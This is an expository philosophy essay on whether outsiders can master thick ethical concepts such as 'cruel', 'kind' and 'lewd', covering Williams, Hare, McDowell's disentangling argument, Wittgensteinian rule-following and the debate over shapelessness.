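# Whether thick ethical concepts can be mastered without sharing the evaluative outlook

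## What is a thick concept, and what counts as mastering one?

Moral words range from the very general, such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", to the much more specific, such as "cruel", "generous", "courageous" and "lewd". Suppose a neighbour says that a man did something bad to his brother. We learn that the neighbour disapproves, but almost nothing about what the man did. He may have stolen, lied or stayed away from a funeral. If the neighbour says instead that the man was cruel to his brother, the neighbour still expresses disapproval, but we also expect that the brother suffered and that the man either wanted this or did not much mind it.

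Using a thick concept, such as cruel, involves both evaluation and substantial description. A thin concept, such as bad, is a general evaluative concept with little or no descriptive content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with "selfish". Calling an act selfish normally means evaluating it as bad in some way, but an act is selfish only if the agent gives herself some priority over others, and many bad acts don't meet that condition.

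This double character has led to a long dispute about whether outsiders can learn words like "cruel" or "chaste". People use such words from within an evaluative outlook, that is, the concerns and standards of a community that give the concept its use. An outsider is someone indifferent or hostile to those concerns. If description alone settles which acts are cruel, an outsider should in principle be able to identify them as well as anyone, much as a teetotaller can learn to tell one wine from another. But if the evaluation also helps settle which acts are cruel, the outsider may misjudge cases that every insider finds easy. The answer depends heavily on what counts as learning the word and on how far the outsider is from the outlook.

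### Thick and thin concepts

Thick concepts also occur outside ethics. "Gullible" evaluates people as thinkers, and "gaudy" evaluates things as objects of taste. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, gives an example from prudence, in which it would be wrong to walk along the edge of a certain cliff, and the edge is dangerous. Calling the walk "wrong" gives only a reason to keep off, while calling the edge "dangerous" gives that reason and also some idea of what the edge is like, since it may be high or crumbling.

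The difference between thick and thin concepts may well be one of degree. Samuel Scheffler argued this in 1987, and *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology* ranks "good" as thinner than "praiseworthy", and "praiseworthy" as thinner than "courageous".

The rough definition also includes more concepts than most writers want. Eklund (2011) points out in *What are Thick Concepts?* that anyone can construct a concept of the form "good and D", where D is some description. "Good and wooden" both describes and evaluates, but its two parts are clearly separable, so an outsider could identify the wooden things without sharing the evaluation. Eklund suspects that thick concepts fall into several subclasses and that a fully general account of them may be impossible. The dispute about outsiders concerns concepts like rude, lewd and cruel, where it is hard to say what would be left without the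 evaluation.

Most of the literature also distinguishes terms from concepts. A term is a word, and a concept is, roughly, what someone uses the word to express. One word can express several concepts, as "bank" does, so two people who both call the same woman "chaste" may or may not share a concept.

### Guided by the world, and guiding action

The term "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams seems to have adapted it from Gilbert Ryle's phrase "thick description", which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had adopted for accounts of conduct that include people's intentions and the local significance of what they do. Williams's examples include coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. He held that the application of such concepts is both "world-guided and action-guiding".

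The application of a thick concept is world-guided because people can apply the concept rightly or wrongly, and those who have acquired it can agree, often at once, on whether it fits a new situation. Some disagreements about marginal cases may be impossible to resolve, but Williams did not take this to show that the word's use was no longer determined by the facts. The application is action-guiding because the fact that the concept applies often gives someone a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. For example, if a story would be a lie, that is a reason not to tell it, but people sometimes tell it anyway to spare a friend.

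This way of distinguishing thick concepts from thin ones has a weakness. Moral realists, who think there are objective facts about value, will say that the world guides the application of "good" too. Eklund adds that specifying "the world in its descriptive respects" does not help, since on many theories some purely descriptive phrase could ascribe the property of goodness. Scanlon considers the suggestion that world-guidedness is just a matter of greater empirical content, which would fit the view that thickness comes in degrees. The weakness matters little for the question about outsiders, because it is enough that concepts like brutality have both features and that how they can have both needs explaining.

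R. M. Hare had offered an account of thick terms long before Williams wrote. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he distinguished primarily evaluative words, whose evaluative meaning is more stable than their descriptive meaning, from secondarily evaluative words, whose descriptive meaning is more stable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Hare identified these two classes with thin and thick terms in 1997. Williams opposed Hare's account but thought it the clearest of its kind. On that account, a thick term has a descriptive content with a prescription attached. To call an act treacherous is to say that it has a certain character and that one ought not to do acts of that character.

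The description alone then determines which acts the word applies to. As Williams noted, it follows that there could be a second word that picked out exactly the same acts but carried no evaluation. An outsider could learn the second word and so know where insiders apply the first. Williams saw no reason to believe that such a word must be available, and John McDowell had argued in 1981 that an outsider could not learn to use a thick concept in this way.

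The extension of a concept is everything, actual and possible, to which it correctly applies. The extension of "cruel" includes acts that nobody has yet committed, so a list of everything people have called cruel so far would be incomplete, and it would also contain some mistakes. Extension is different from meaning. All water is H2O, but people used the word "water" competently for thousands of years before chemistry existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the parallel with "chaste". A description that is no part of what "chaste" means might happen to fit all and only chaste people, and an outsider who discovered it could sort people by it. An outsider might therefore know a word's extension without knowing its meaning, or the reverse.

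The dispute also bears on what evaluations are. Cognitivists hold that evaluative judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that such judgments mainly express attitudes or prescriptions, which, like orders, are neither true nor false. Thick concepts are awkward for non-cognitivists because "he murdered her" sounds like both a condemnation and a statement of fact that a jury could get wrong. A. J. Ayer treated several thick words as expressing only attitudes. If "murder" were treated the same way, there would be no fact about whether anyone had ever committed murder. Most non-cognitivists have instead followed Hare in dividing a thick concept into a description and an attitude. If the description alone determines what the concept applies to, a person doesn't need the attitude to identify those things. Cognitivists can accept or reject such a division.

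### Grades of mastery

On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, McDowell seems to have taken mastering a word's extension to mean something like being able to apply the word correctly, even in novel cases, and to recognise errors in one's own use. That is mastery in the ordinary sense, though people credit one another with knowing a word when they can do much less, and some philosophers ask for more.

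The least demanding ability is sorting familiar cases, which takes only memory and a little tolerance for variation. A small child whose parents have told her that pulling the cat's tail is cruel can repeat the verdict, and can say the same about pulling a dog's tail.

Extending the word to new cases takes more, since a new case may differ from the old ones in ways nobody listed beforehand. Someone who learned "generous" from gifts of money has to decide whether it applies to a busy woman who gives up her evenings to keep a lonely colleague company. Generosity may require different things with money, time and emotional support, and how offensive a remark must be to count as rude may depend on who is present. Williams called this the question of how people "go on" from one application of a concept to another. He thought the answer depends on the interest the concept represents, whereas on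 Hare's analysis it depends only on the description.

Mastery also involves catching mistakes. Williams imagined a community whose members withdraw a judgment when they find that the circumstances were not what they had supposed. For example, they might call a man a coward for leaving the fight, then take it back when they learn that he had gone to fetch help. Catching the insiders' mistakes as well as one's own is a harder test, and it distinguishes knowing the concept's extension, the cases it applies to, from predicting what insiders will say. Someone who only predicts will reproduce the insiders' errors along with their correct verdicts. If a village mistakes a shy newcomer for an arrogant one, the predictor will call him arrogant too, but someone who knows the extension can say that the village has misjudged him.

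Someone who has mastered "cruel" can also explain why the word applies to an act, by naming the features that count in favour of it and knowing which further facts would count against it. Demanding a general formula would be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Margaret Little, observes that we would struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on our understanding of cruelty. If insiders cannot give a formula, an outsider's failure to give one does not show that they lack the concept. It is more reasonable to ask for explanations of individual cases, which most insiders can give.

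The remaining ability is using the concept in one's own decisions, as when a soldier stays at his post because he thinks leaving would be cowardly. Williams allowed that a sympathetic observer might follow a community's use of a concept, anticipate it and even join in discussions of it, while the concept was still not really his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which competence with an evaluative concept already requires a grasp of its general evaluative point, meaning the kind of difference that being cowardly or rude can make in practice. Grasping that point does not yet amount to letting the cowardice of an act count in one's own choices. Bergqvist describes a reading on which thick concepts provide reasons only for those who endorse the value as part of an insider's outlook. If that is right, an outsider cannot use them in this way.

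### Grades of sharing an outlook

"Outsider" covers people in very different positions. An insider in the full sense endorses the evaluation. She thinks cruelty is bad, for example, or chastity good, and praises and blames people accordingly. Someone who does not endorse the evaluation may still have a related concern. An atheist who does not use the word "blasphemous" himself may care about respecting what other people hold dear, which helps when he tries to work out what believers will find blasphemous.

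A person may also lack any such concern but be able to imagine having it, as a novelist can write from inside a character she dislikes. By imagining it, she grasps the concept's evaluative point, which is what the community is praising, blaming or watching for when it uses the word. Someone who knows about the evaluation only as a fact understands less. A visitor may have read that the members of a sect admire a certain trait, and may be able to report how strongly and in whom, without any sense of why anyone would admire it. The person who understands least does not notice the evaluation at all and takes the word for a neutral label.

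Discussions of outsiders do not always distinguish between these people. In presenting McDowell's argument, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who cannot even imaginatively engage with a certain sexual morality, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who does not share the evaluative perspective, a description that fits many more people. Kirchin asks how far a person must sincerely hold a concept's evaluative point to understand the concept. He notes that much of anthropology might be impossible if anthropologists had to hold that point as their subjects do.

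The choice matters a great deal, as the example of "chaste" shows. The word applies to a certain kind of sexual restraint, and people who call someone chaste normally convey that the restraint is good. Many people now reject that praise. They tend to avoid the word even in questions and denials, because "Isolde isn't chaste" seems to endorse the ideal as much as "Isolde is chaste" does. But avoiding the word does not obviously change what it is true of, and Eklund remarks that such refusals leave the facts as they were.

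A man who does not grasp the evaluation in "chaste" could still learn to sort familiar cases by hearing a village's verdicts for a year. He could learn that the nun and the engaged couple waiting for their wedding count as chaste, and that the innkeeper's son does not. Neither Hare nor McDowell has any reason to deny this. At the other extreme, mastery might include using the concept in one's own decisions. A woman who sees nothing good in chastity would then lack mastery, because she cannot turn down an invitation on the ground that accepting would be unchaste, unless she is pretending or worried about her reputation. This follows almost directly from the description of the case, and it leaves open whether the concept divides into descriptive and evaluative parts.

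Now suppose the same woman went to a convent school and lost her faith at twenty. She rejects the ideal but remembers well what it was like to be held to it. She can probably say what the nuns would make of a situation they never discussed, and she may notice when a priest misapplies the word to a girl who has only bought a red dress. Her case is some evidence that a person can apply the word to new situations and catch mistakes without endorsing the ideal, but it is no evidence that a person can do so without imagination, since she has plenty of it.

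The hard combination is new cases and an outsider who knows only whom the village praises, or not even that. A husband and wife read erotic novels aloud to each other, a man abstains for years only because he is afraid of disease, and a widow remarries within the month. The villagers may have views on all three, and someone who sees what they admire in restraint has some idea of where to begin. The visitor with his year of recorded verdicts has to find some other similarity between these people and the nun. Hare and McDowell disagree about whether there must be one for him to find.

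## Why did McDowell think an outsider could not apply such a concept?

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell mainly discussed whether values belong to the world or only to our reactions to it. He thought that philosophers who held the second view were committed to saying that an outsider could always learn where a value concept applies, and he doubted that an outsider could.

### Hare, Mackie and the neutral feature

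McDowell was arguing against Hare and J. L. Mackie (*Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, 1977), who disagreed about what people do when they call an act good or cruel. Hare thought they were mainly prescribing, while Mackie thought they were stating beliefs, all of them false because the world contains no moral features. McDowell thought this difference did not matter for his purposes. According to Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, McDowell took both men to hold that we project values onto a world that has none, though he admitted that this wording did not strictly fit Hare.

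A ripe tomato looks red to most of us, but a creature with a very different constitution might see no colours without being under any illusion. One might conclude that a description of the world as it really is would leave colours out. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, traces non-cognitivism to a similar thought about values, which also seem to depend on how creatures like us respond.

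On this view, a competent user of a word like "courageous" does two things. The speaker detects a feature that the act has regardless of what anyone values, and tends to take up an attitude to that feature that makes the act seem admirable. Allan Gibbard, a later non-cognitivist, imagined a tribe, the Kumi, whose word "gopa" works in roughly this way. When the Kumi see that someone has killed a member of another group in the face of danger, they conclude that the killing was gopa and then glory in it. A visitor who finds the practice horrible could still pick out the gopa killings as reliably as the Kumi do. McDowell asked whether every value concept works this way.

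Hare made a description of the neutral feature part of the word's meaning. Mackie thought there had to be such a feature but did not make it part of the meaning, so a competent speaker might respond to it without being able to say what it was. McDowell meant his argument to apply to both views.

### The disentangling argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the use of every value concept divides into detecting a neutral feature and taking an attitude to it, then an outsider could master the extension of any value concept without grasping its evaluative point.
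2. There are value concepts whose extension an outsider could not master without grasping the evaluative point.
3. So the use of those concepts does not divide in this way.

Philosophers call this the disentangling argument, although its conclusion is that disentangling is impossible. The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to dispute at least one premise.

Premise 1 depends on the two components being independent. If the neutral feature exists whether or not anyone admires it, and detecting it and admiring it are separate abilities, then someone could have the first ability without the second, as the visitor to the Kumi does.

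To support premise 2, McDowell asked his readers to imagine an outsider trying to predict a fairly close-knit community's verdicts about a virtue, as the community conceives of it. He accepted that someone could predict these verdicts without sharing the community's admiration for the virtue. His outsider, however, predicts "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". A woman who has lost her faith but remembers what the nuns admired in chastity is therefore no counterexample, however well she predicts their verdicts. A counterexample would have to be someone like a visitor who predicts well from a notebook of past verdicts, with no idea why anyone would care about them.

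McDowell asked whether it was at all plausible that the neutral feature could always be singled out, and left readers to judge for themselves, without proving that an outsider would fail. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, thinks the burden of proof falls on Hare, because Hare needs every thick concept to have a neutral feature, so a single counterexample would be enough for McDowell. That seems right, but McDowell still has to supply the counterexample.

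### Twenty cases and a new one

Suppose a visitor has no understanding of the sexual morality behind the word "lewd", and villagers describe twenty cases to him and tell him which are lewd. Twelve are, including a carter's gesture at a barmaid to amuse his friends, a song at the harvest supper, and a postcard of a bather that the blacksmith passes round for a joke. The other eight, which are not lewd, include a nurse washing a patient, newlyweds kissing at the church door, and a marble nude in the squire's hall.

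The visitor first supposes that an act is lewd if it displays a naked body, but the cases of the nurse and the marble nude rule that out. He then supposes that lewd acts refer to sex or nakedness to raise a laugh, which fits all twenty cases.

In a new case, a neighbour at a funeral tea holds the widow's hand too long and murmurs that she will find the nights cold now. The visitor says the remark is not lewd, because nobody has mentioned sex and nobody is laughing. The villagers say it obviously is. The visitor can amend his rule to cover hints, but an hour later the doctor says much the same thing to the widow, meaning that she should keep a fire in her bedroom. The visitor can add that the speaker must desire the listener. But the schoolmaster has loved the widow for thirty years and his hand also lingers, and the villagers think he is sad rather than lewd.

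Someone who understands what the villagers have against lewdness can ask of each of the three men whether he is treating the widow's grief as an opportunity. The visitor has only his rule and its amendments. McDowell suggested that the amendments may never end, because the lewd cases may have nothing in common that could be stated in neutral terms. Philosophers now call this claim shapelessness.

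This would not have persuaded Hare, because what a man wants, what he hints at and who is listening are all matters of fact. The visitor's latest rule is longer than his first but just as descriptive, and after a few hundred more cases he might have one that works. The example cannot settle whether he would, since anyone can devise a new case that defeats a rule drawn from twenty old ones, even for an ordinary descriptive word like "chair".

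Hare replied to the argument in 1997. He imagined a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities that people esteem and call kind, but who does not esteem them himself. Someone new then turns up whose qualities are very similar but not identical. Hare saw no difficulty in predicting that people will esteem the newcomer too and call him kind. He thought the argument weak and was surprised that anyone relied on it.

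Blomberg objects that Hare has assumed what he needed to show, namely that the qualities people call kind are purely descriptive ones, which the hard-bitten man can recognise and extrapolate from. The phrase "very like" is also a problem, because a new person will resemble the old examples in some ways and differ in others, and the hard-bitten man has to know which resemblances count. If he works this out by asking what people who value kindness would care about, he is already making sense of their esteem, and he is not the person McDowell had in mind. Hare seems to have been answering a different claim, that one has to share an evaluation to predict from it.

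### What a number series has to do with it

McDowell's title refers to Wittgenstein's discussion of rules in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way as before.

He is wrong, but it is hard to say why. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the rule "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". More examples would not remove the difficulty, because any finite stretch of a series fits many rules.

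Saul Kripke gave a similar example in 1982. Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and has always answered correctly. His answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

If we ask Jones for 67 + 92, the correct answer is 159 under addition and 5 under quus. What makes it true that he has been adding all along?

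Croom considers four suggestions about what in Jones's mind could settle the matter. It could not be a complete list of sums, since there are infinitely many. It could be a few sums together with the thought "and so on in the same way", but what counts as the same way is what was in doubt. A further rule for interpreting "and so on" would also need interpreting. The fourth suggestion is a disposition to give certain answers, but if the rule Jones follows is simply whatever he is disposed to do, then no answer he is disposed to give could be a mistake.

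Wittgenstein himself responded that following a rule is a custom or practice. Dodd (2023), in *'Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity'*, explains that, given our shared nature and training, one way of continuing counts for us as carrying on as before, and the rival rules do not occur to us as options. We do not need to consult an interpretation before writing 1002.

McDowell used this to attack a picture of rules that he thought lay behind non-cognitivism. In this picture, a rule is like rails that run ahead through all the cases nobody has reached yet, and someone could trace them without sharing the reactions of the people who follow the rule. Understanding the rule means "having one's mental wheels engaged with an independently traceable rail". McDowell argued that the wheels explain nothing, because any mental state we attribute to Jones goes beyond the evidence of his past answers and gives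 us no better grounds for expecting him to answer 159. He thought that once we give up the wheels, we should be suspicious of the rails as well.

A non-cognitivist who accepts the picture will say that the things the villagers call "lewd" must share a neutral feature. Otherwise nothing would guide the villagers from one case to the next, and their use of the word would be, in McDowell's phrase, "a kind of sounding off". But this is a bad reason for insisting on the feature if the picture is wrong even about adding 2. In arithmetic, too, people go on in the same way partly because they share certain responses, and nobody concludes that they are just making noises.

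This supports premise 2 only by removing one reason for rejecting it, the conviction that there must be a neutral feature for an outsider to find. Roberts reads the later part of the essay this way, as an attempt to remove a prejudice, and notes that McDowell did not claim to have proved that value concepts lack neutral features.

The number series doesn't show that the visitor would fail with "lewd". The considerations about rules apply to every term, including "hard" and "add 2", and the visitor has no trouble with those. He shares enough human reactions with the villagers to write 1002 after 1000. To reach premise 2, McDowell has to add that the reactions needed for "lewd" include some sense of what the villagers object to, which may well be true but isn't supported by the arithmetic example.

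The considerations about rules may even count against premise 1. Blomberg, who thinks the disentangling argument is better off without them, reports this objection from Gerald Lang. Suppose all lewd acts share a neutral feature, and the villagers have always used the word for it. The visitor's records of their past verdicts still fit many different rules, so he may go wrong at the next case anyway, and his failure would be no evidence that the feature is missing. Croom replies that Lang has misread McDowell, who claimed only that, if disentangling were possible, an outsider could in principle master the word's extension without the insiders' perspective. This largely restates the premise. A better reply would compare the visitor with someone learning an ordinary neutral word. Despite Wittgenstein's puzzle, people learn "hard" from a limited number of examples and some correction. If "lewd"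 picks out a neutral feature of a reasonably familiar kind, the visitor should be able to learn it in the same way. On this reading premise 1 survives, and premise 2 becomes the claim that ordinary training would fail to teach him "lewd" although it works for other words.

Another worry is that if shared reactions help to determine what a rule requires, the villagers might seem unable to go wrong together, and an outsider would have no errors of theirs to catch. *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (McDowell 1984) opens by likening the meaning of a word to a contract, which obliges those who have learned the word to go on in certain ways. McDowell wanted a middle position, on which what a concept requires in a new case depends in some way on us, but not on anyone's verdict about that case. Dodd doubts that such a position exists. If our practices help our concepts to extend to new cases, he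 argues, then even the fact that diamonds are hard depends partly on what we find it natural to say. Mastery of an extension requires that a whole village could misjudge a particular newcomer, and McDowell's position does at least allow this.

Premise 2 therefore needs support from examples. Croom describes a man trying to read in a hospital room full of crying babies, who slaps each of them to keep them quiet. He shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but nobody would call him courageous. Croom concludes that it takes an evaluative outlook to see which acts of strength and determination count as courageous. But courage also requires some risk to the agent, and the man faces none, so adding risk to the description excludes him without appealing to an evaluative outlook. Stephan Burton's example of "delicate" is harder to answer. Many delicate things are small, pale and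 fragile, but most things with those qualities are merely bland. Croom adds that a piece of rotting flesh may have all three. Excluding rotten things from the definition would still leave the bland ones, and it isn't obvious what neutral addition would exclude them.

### An older idea, and a misattributed one

The thought behind premise 2 is older than McDowell's essay. In a note to *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams discussed the suggestion that nobody could pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its evaluative interest. He called it "basically a Wittgensteinian idea" and reported that he had first heard it from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch in a seminar in the 1950s.

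Foot and Murdoch were both then arguing against the kind of moral philosophy Hare represented. Bergqvist describes Foot as reversing the usual order of explanation, so that general terms like "good" depend on specific ones like "rude". Murdoch, in "Vision and Choice in Morality" (1956), questioned the terms of Foot's dispute with Hare. Foot's published argument about "rude" (1958) does not fit easily with the idea Williams remembered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it as the claim that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If that description is neutral, as Foot's argument requires, it would help an outsider a good deal in applying the word.

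The idea as Williams reported it is also stronger than McDowell needed. It requires an outsider to share the interest behind the concept, whereas McDowell required only that the outsider try to make sense of it. Williams did not endorse the stronger version, since he thought an observer could follow a community's usage by grasping its evaluative point in imagination.

When Williams discussed the argument, he cited two other papers by McDowell, from 1978 and 1979, rather than the 1981 essay. Later writers have mostly cited the 1981 essay and taken it to be about thick concepts. In their version, the argument is that a thick concept cannot be analysed into a thin evaluation and a non-evaluative description, because if it could, an outsider would be able to master its extension.

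Roberts found that McDowell did not give this argument. McDowell asked whether every evaluative classification must have a corresponding neutral one, which may or may not be part of the word's meaning. He never distinguished thick concepts from thin ones in the essay. The passages he referred to in Mackie concern thin concepts, and those in Hare concern both kinds. Since thin concepts are supposed to have no descriptive content, McDowell cannot have used "disentangling" to mean dividing a concept's content into a descriptive part and an evaluative part.

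McDowell also went further than the usual version by suggesting why the outsider would fail. Most moral philosophers accept that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, which means that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If the neighbour's remark to the widow was lewd and the doctor's was not, the two remarks must also differ in some other way, perhaps in tone or intention. McDowell pointed out that it does not follow that some neutral feature distinguishes all lewd remarks from all others. The neighbour's remark may differ from the doctor's in one way and from the schoolmaster's in another, and the list of lewd acts may go on indefinitely without any neutral way of grouping just those acts together.

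The outsider therefore matters less in McDowell's own argument than in the usual version, where his failure is the whole case against dividing thick concepts. McDowell's underlying claim is about how evaluative classifications in general relate to neutral ones, and the outsider's failure is more like a symptom of that relation. Evidence that outsiders apply "lewd" badly would fit this claim, but it would also fit others, such as the claim that the neutral pattern exists and is very complicated.

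### Which views does the argument affect?

Descriptive equivalence is the claim that for every thick concept there is, or could be, a purely non-evaluative description with the same extension. Hare's analysis commits him to it, as one can see from Roberts's example of "tactful". Let T stand for some neutral description of tactful acts. A simple analysis would be:

x is tactful if and only if x is T, and x is good in virtue of being T.

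Hare also held that moral judgments are universalisable, so anyone who judges one act good because it is T must, to be consistent, judge every other T act good too. Requiring a tactful act to be good as well as T therefore excludes no T acts, and T by itself has the same extension as "tactful". An outsider could then apply the word by checking only for T, which premise 2 rules out for at least some words.

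A philosopher can divide a thick concept into a description and an evaluation without accepting descriptive equivalence. Roberts describes several analyses of this kind. In one, fitting the description T makes an act good in some contexts but not in others, and no rule determines which. An outsider who knew only what T meant would then misapply "tactful", as McDowell expected, even though the concept has two components. The disentangling argument therefore refutes only the combination of descriptive equivalence with separability, the general view that the components are distinct.

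The argument is less decisive than it looks even against descriptive equivalence. The equivalent description need not be part of the word's meaning, just as "H2O" is not part of the meaning of "water". Premise 2 must therefore hold even for a visitor who investigates lewdness as patiently as a chemist investigates water, not only for one who stops after twenty cases. There might also be an equivalent description too long for anyone to learn, in which case an ordinary outsider would fail even though descriptive equivalence was true. To exclude that possibility, we would have to judge that even an outsider with unlimited time and memory would fail, and few people can reliably judge what is plausible for someone like that.

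Non-cognitivism as a whole does not depend on whether concepts like these track neutral features. Ayer could accept McDowell's conclusion that they don't, and agree that moral language is a kind of sounding off. Gibbard and Simon Blackburn wanted to treat moral judgments as answerable to reasons, but they denied that this requires one neutral feature behind each concept. Blackburn wrote in 1981 that ethics needs some notion of consistency, but a weaker one. It bothers people if they judge two acts differently and can't point to any difference between them. He also accepted that outsiders might be unable to master some evaluative words, such as "funny". A visitor with no sense of humour might record a village's laughter for years and never learn to predict it, but Blackburn did not think this made being funny anything more than a matter of what amuses people.

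## Do the things called kind or cruel share a pattern an outsider could find?

Shapelessness is the claim that no non-evaluative similarity unites the things that fall under an evaluative concept. Examples make it easiest to believe. Pekka Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014), quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party may all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not. "Causing pain without a good enough reason" comes close to describing what the cruel acts share and the spinal tap lacks, but "good enough" is itself an evaluation.

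### A list that must exist

According to supervenience, two acts cannot differ evaluatively if they are alike in every non-evaluative respect, including the motives of the people involved, their history together and everything that happens afterwards. Roberts points out that this principle concerns only how evaluative features vary with non-evaluative ones. It does not imply that an act is kind because of its non-evaluative features, although most philosophers believe that too.

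Given supervenience, we can construct a non-evaluative condition that matches "kind" exactly. Take every possible kind act and give each a complete non-evaluative description, D1, D2, D3 and so on. Then:

x is kind if and only if x is D1, or x is D2, or x is D3, or ...

Every kind act meets this condition, because its own description is on the list. No other act meets it, because any act that fits a description on the list matches some kind act in every non-evaluative respect, so by supervenience it is kind too.

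If an endless list counts as a description, then anyone who accepts supervenience must accept that descriptive equivalence is true of every thick concept. But the list doesn't help an outsider, because to add a new description to it, someone must already know that the act is kind. A list of even numbers and a list of winning lottery numbers could both go on for ever, but someone who has seen the first page of each can continue only the even numbers. McDowell doubted whether the list for "kind" has a pattern that would let an outsider continue it.

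Inventing a neutral word, say "kint", for all the acts called kind might not help the outsider. McDowell thought people might have to learn "kind" before they could learn such a word, and that they would then have to ask whether an act was kind to find out whether it was kint.

### Refusing a child chocolate

Kirchin gives an example of how hard it might be for an outsider to continue the list of things called kind or cruel. An adult refuses to share chocolate with a young child who desperately wants some. This may be cruel, but it may be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. If someone has hurt the child's feelings and she needs comforting, it may be kinder to share despite the harm to her teeth. Kirchin also imagines the insiders learning that the child is upset over something trivial, and then that it was not so trivial after all.

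"Trivial" is an evaluation, so an outsider has to work with the facts behind it. In the version below, those facts are about a cup. In every case the child desperately wants the chocolate and the adult refuses.

| Case | Adult is protecting her teeth | Child is crying | Child got the blue cup, not the red one | Red cup was a present from her grandmother | Is refusing kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
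| 1 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In case 3, another girl has been calling her names. In case 4, she is crying only about the colour of her cup. In case 5, she hardly ever sees her grandmother, and the red cup is what she has to remember her by. A reader may disagree with one of these verdicts but will probably see why someone would give it.

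After two cases, an outsider might suppose that refusing is kind if and only if the adult is protecting the child's teeth, but that rule fails in case 3. If he adds that the child must not be crying, he gets case 4 wrong, and if he then makes an exception for children with blue cups, he gets case 5 wrong.

Even in this small example, many rules are open to the outsider. Four yes/no features can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A rule gives a verdict on each combination, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The table gives five of the sixteen verdicts, which leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules that fit everything he has seen. For any combination he has not seen, half of those rules count refusing as kind and half do not. If a fifth feature also matters, there are 32 combinations, and more than 134 million rules fit the same five cases.

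The arithmetic would be the same for "chair", so these figures don't show that kindness is special. Kindness would be different if there were always more relevant features. Kirchin calls this outrunning, meaning that the extension of "kind" goes beyond any non-evaluative characterisation of the acts we have judged so far.

Kirchin argues that outrunning threatens the outsider in principle only if there are infinitely many ways of being kind. Infinitely many kind acts would not be enough, because one short rule might cover them all, as one covers the infinitely many even numbers. If there were only five ways of being kind, or even 20,005, an outsider with enough time could list them all. If there are infinitely many, an insider who could magically write an endless list could complete it by judging each act, but an outsider with the same ability could do so only by extraordinary luck.

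### Existing, stating and learning

People might draw three different conclusions from the chocolate example. The first is that no pattern exists, so the descriptions on the list have nothing in common except being on it. The second is only that nobody can state the pattern. The third is that nobody can learn it from a finite number of cases without grasping the evaluative point of "kind".

If no pattern exists, there is nothing to state or to learn. If one does exist, it may be easy to learn but hard to state. Most people can recognise a friend's walk from across a field, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. Other patterns are almost impossible to learn from examples, even though the rule is easy to state. A short computer program can produce a long string of digits that looks random, and someone who studied the digits for a month might still have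 no idea what came next.

The second premise of the outsider argument is about what an outsider could master, so the argument needs the conclusion about learning. Little's examples suggest that nobody can state what cruel acts have in common, but this does not support the premise, because an outsider might still learn to recognise cruelty, as people learn to recognise someone's walk without being able to describe it. The claim that no pattern exists would support the premise, but it is stronger than the premise requires.

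McDowell also doubts that the neutral feature exists. The conclusion about learning is not enough to support this doubt, because an outsider would also fail to find a real pattern if it were like the one behind the digits.

Väyrynen makes a related distinction between two readings of shapelessness. On the weaker reading, the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a non-evaluative similarity among cruel acts, a claim hardly anyone needs to dispute. On the stronger reading, cruel acts have no unifying non-evaluative similarity at all, not even one that people might discover by long investigation. Väyrynen argues that only the stronger reading could have the large consequences philosophers have drawn from shapelessness, and that nobody has offered a direct argument for that reading.

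### Learning from finitely many cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, by contrast, argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that a non-evaluative pattern must exist, since otherwise nobody could have learned moral words. They were arguing against moral particularists, who deny that true general principles connect the natural features of acts with moral verdicts.

They begin with a case much like the chocolate example. We learn that someone broke a promise, and we judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide that she was right. Later we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our original judgment. Kirchin's example makes the changing verdicts look unruly, but here they look orderly because each change follows a new piece of descriptive information, and most people would change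 their minds at the same points.

A child learning the word "kind" illustrates the argument. She hears people use it of a few hundred acts, then applies it herself to acts unlike any of these, and other people mostly agree with her. If the descriptions of kind acts had nothing in common, the first few hundred would not help her classify new ones. They evidently do help, so the descriptions must have something in common, and she must have picked it up, whether or not she can say what it is.

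A defender of shapelessness can accept almost all of this. The kind acts the child has heard about have their kindness in common. As Roberts explains McDowell's position, evaluative concepts have a shape, but it is an evaluative one. On this view, the child learns what matters to someone who cares about other people. When she hears about the grandmother's cup, she sees that it bears on the same concern as the name-calling. The outsider knows about both cases but doesn't see what connects them.

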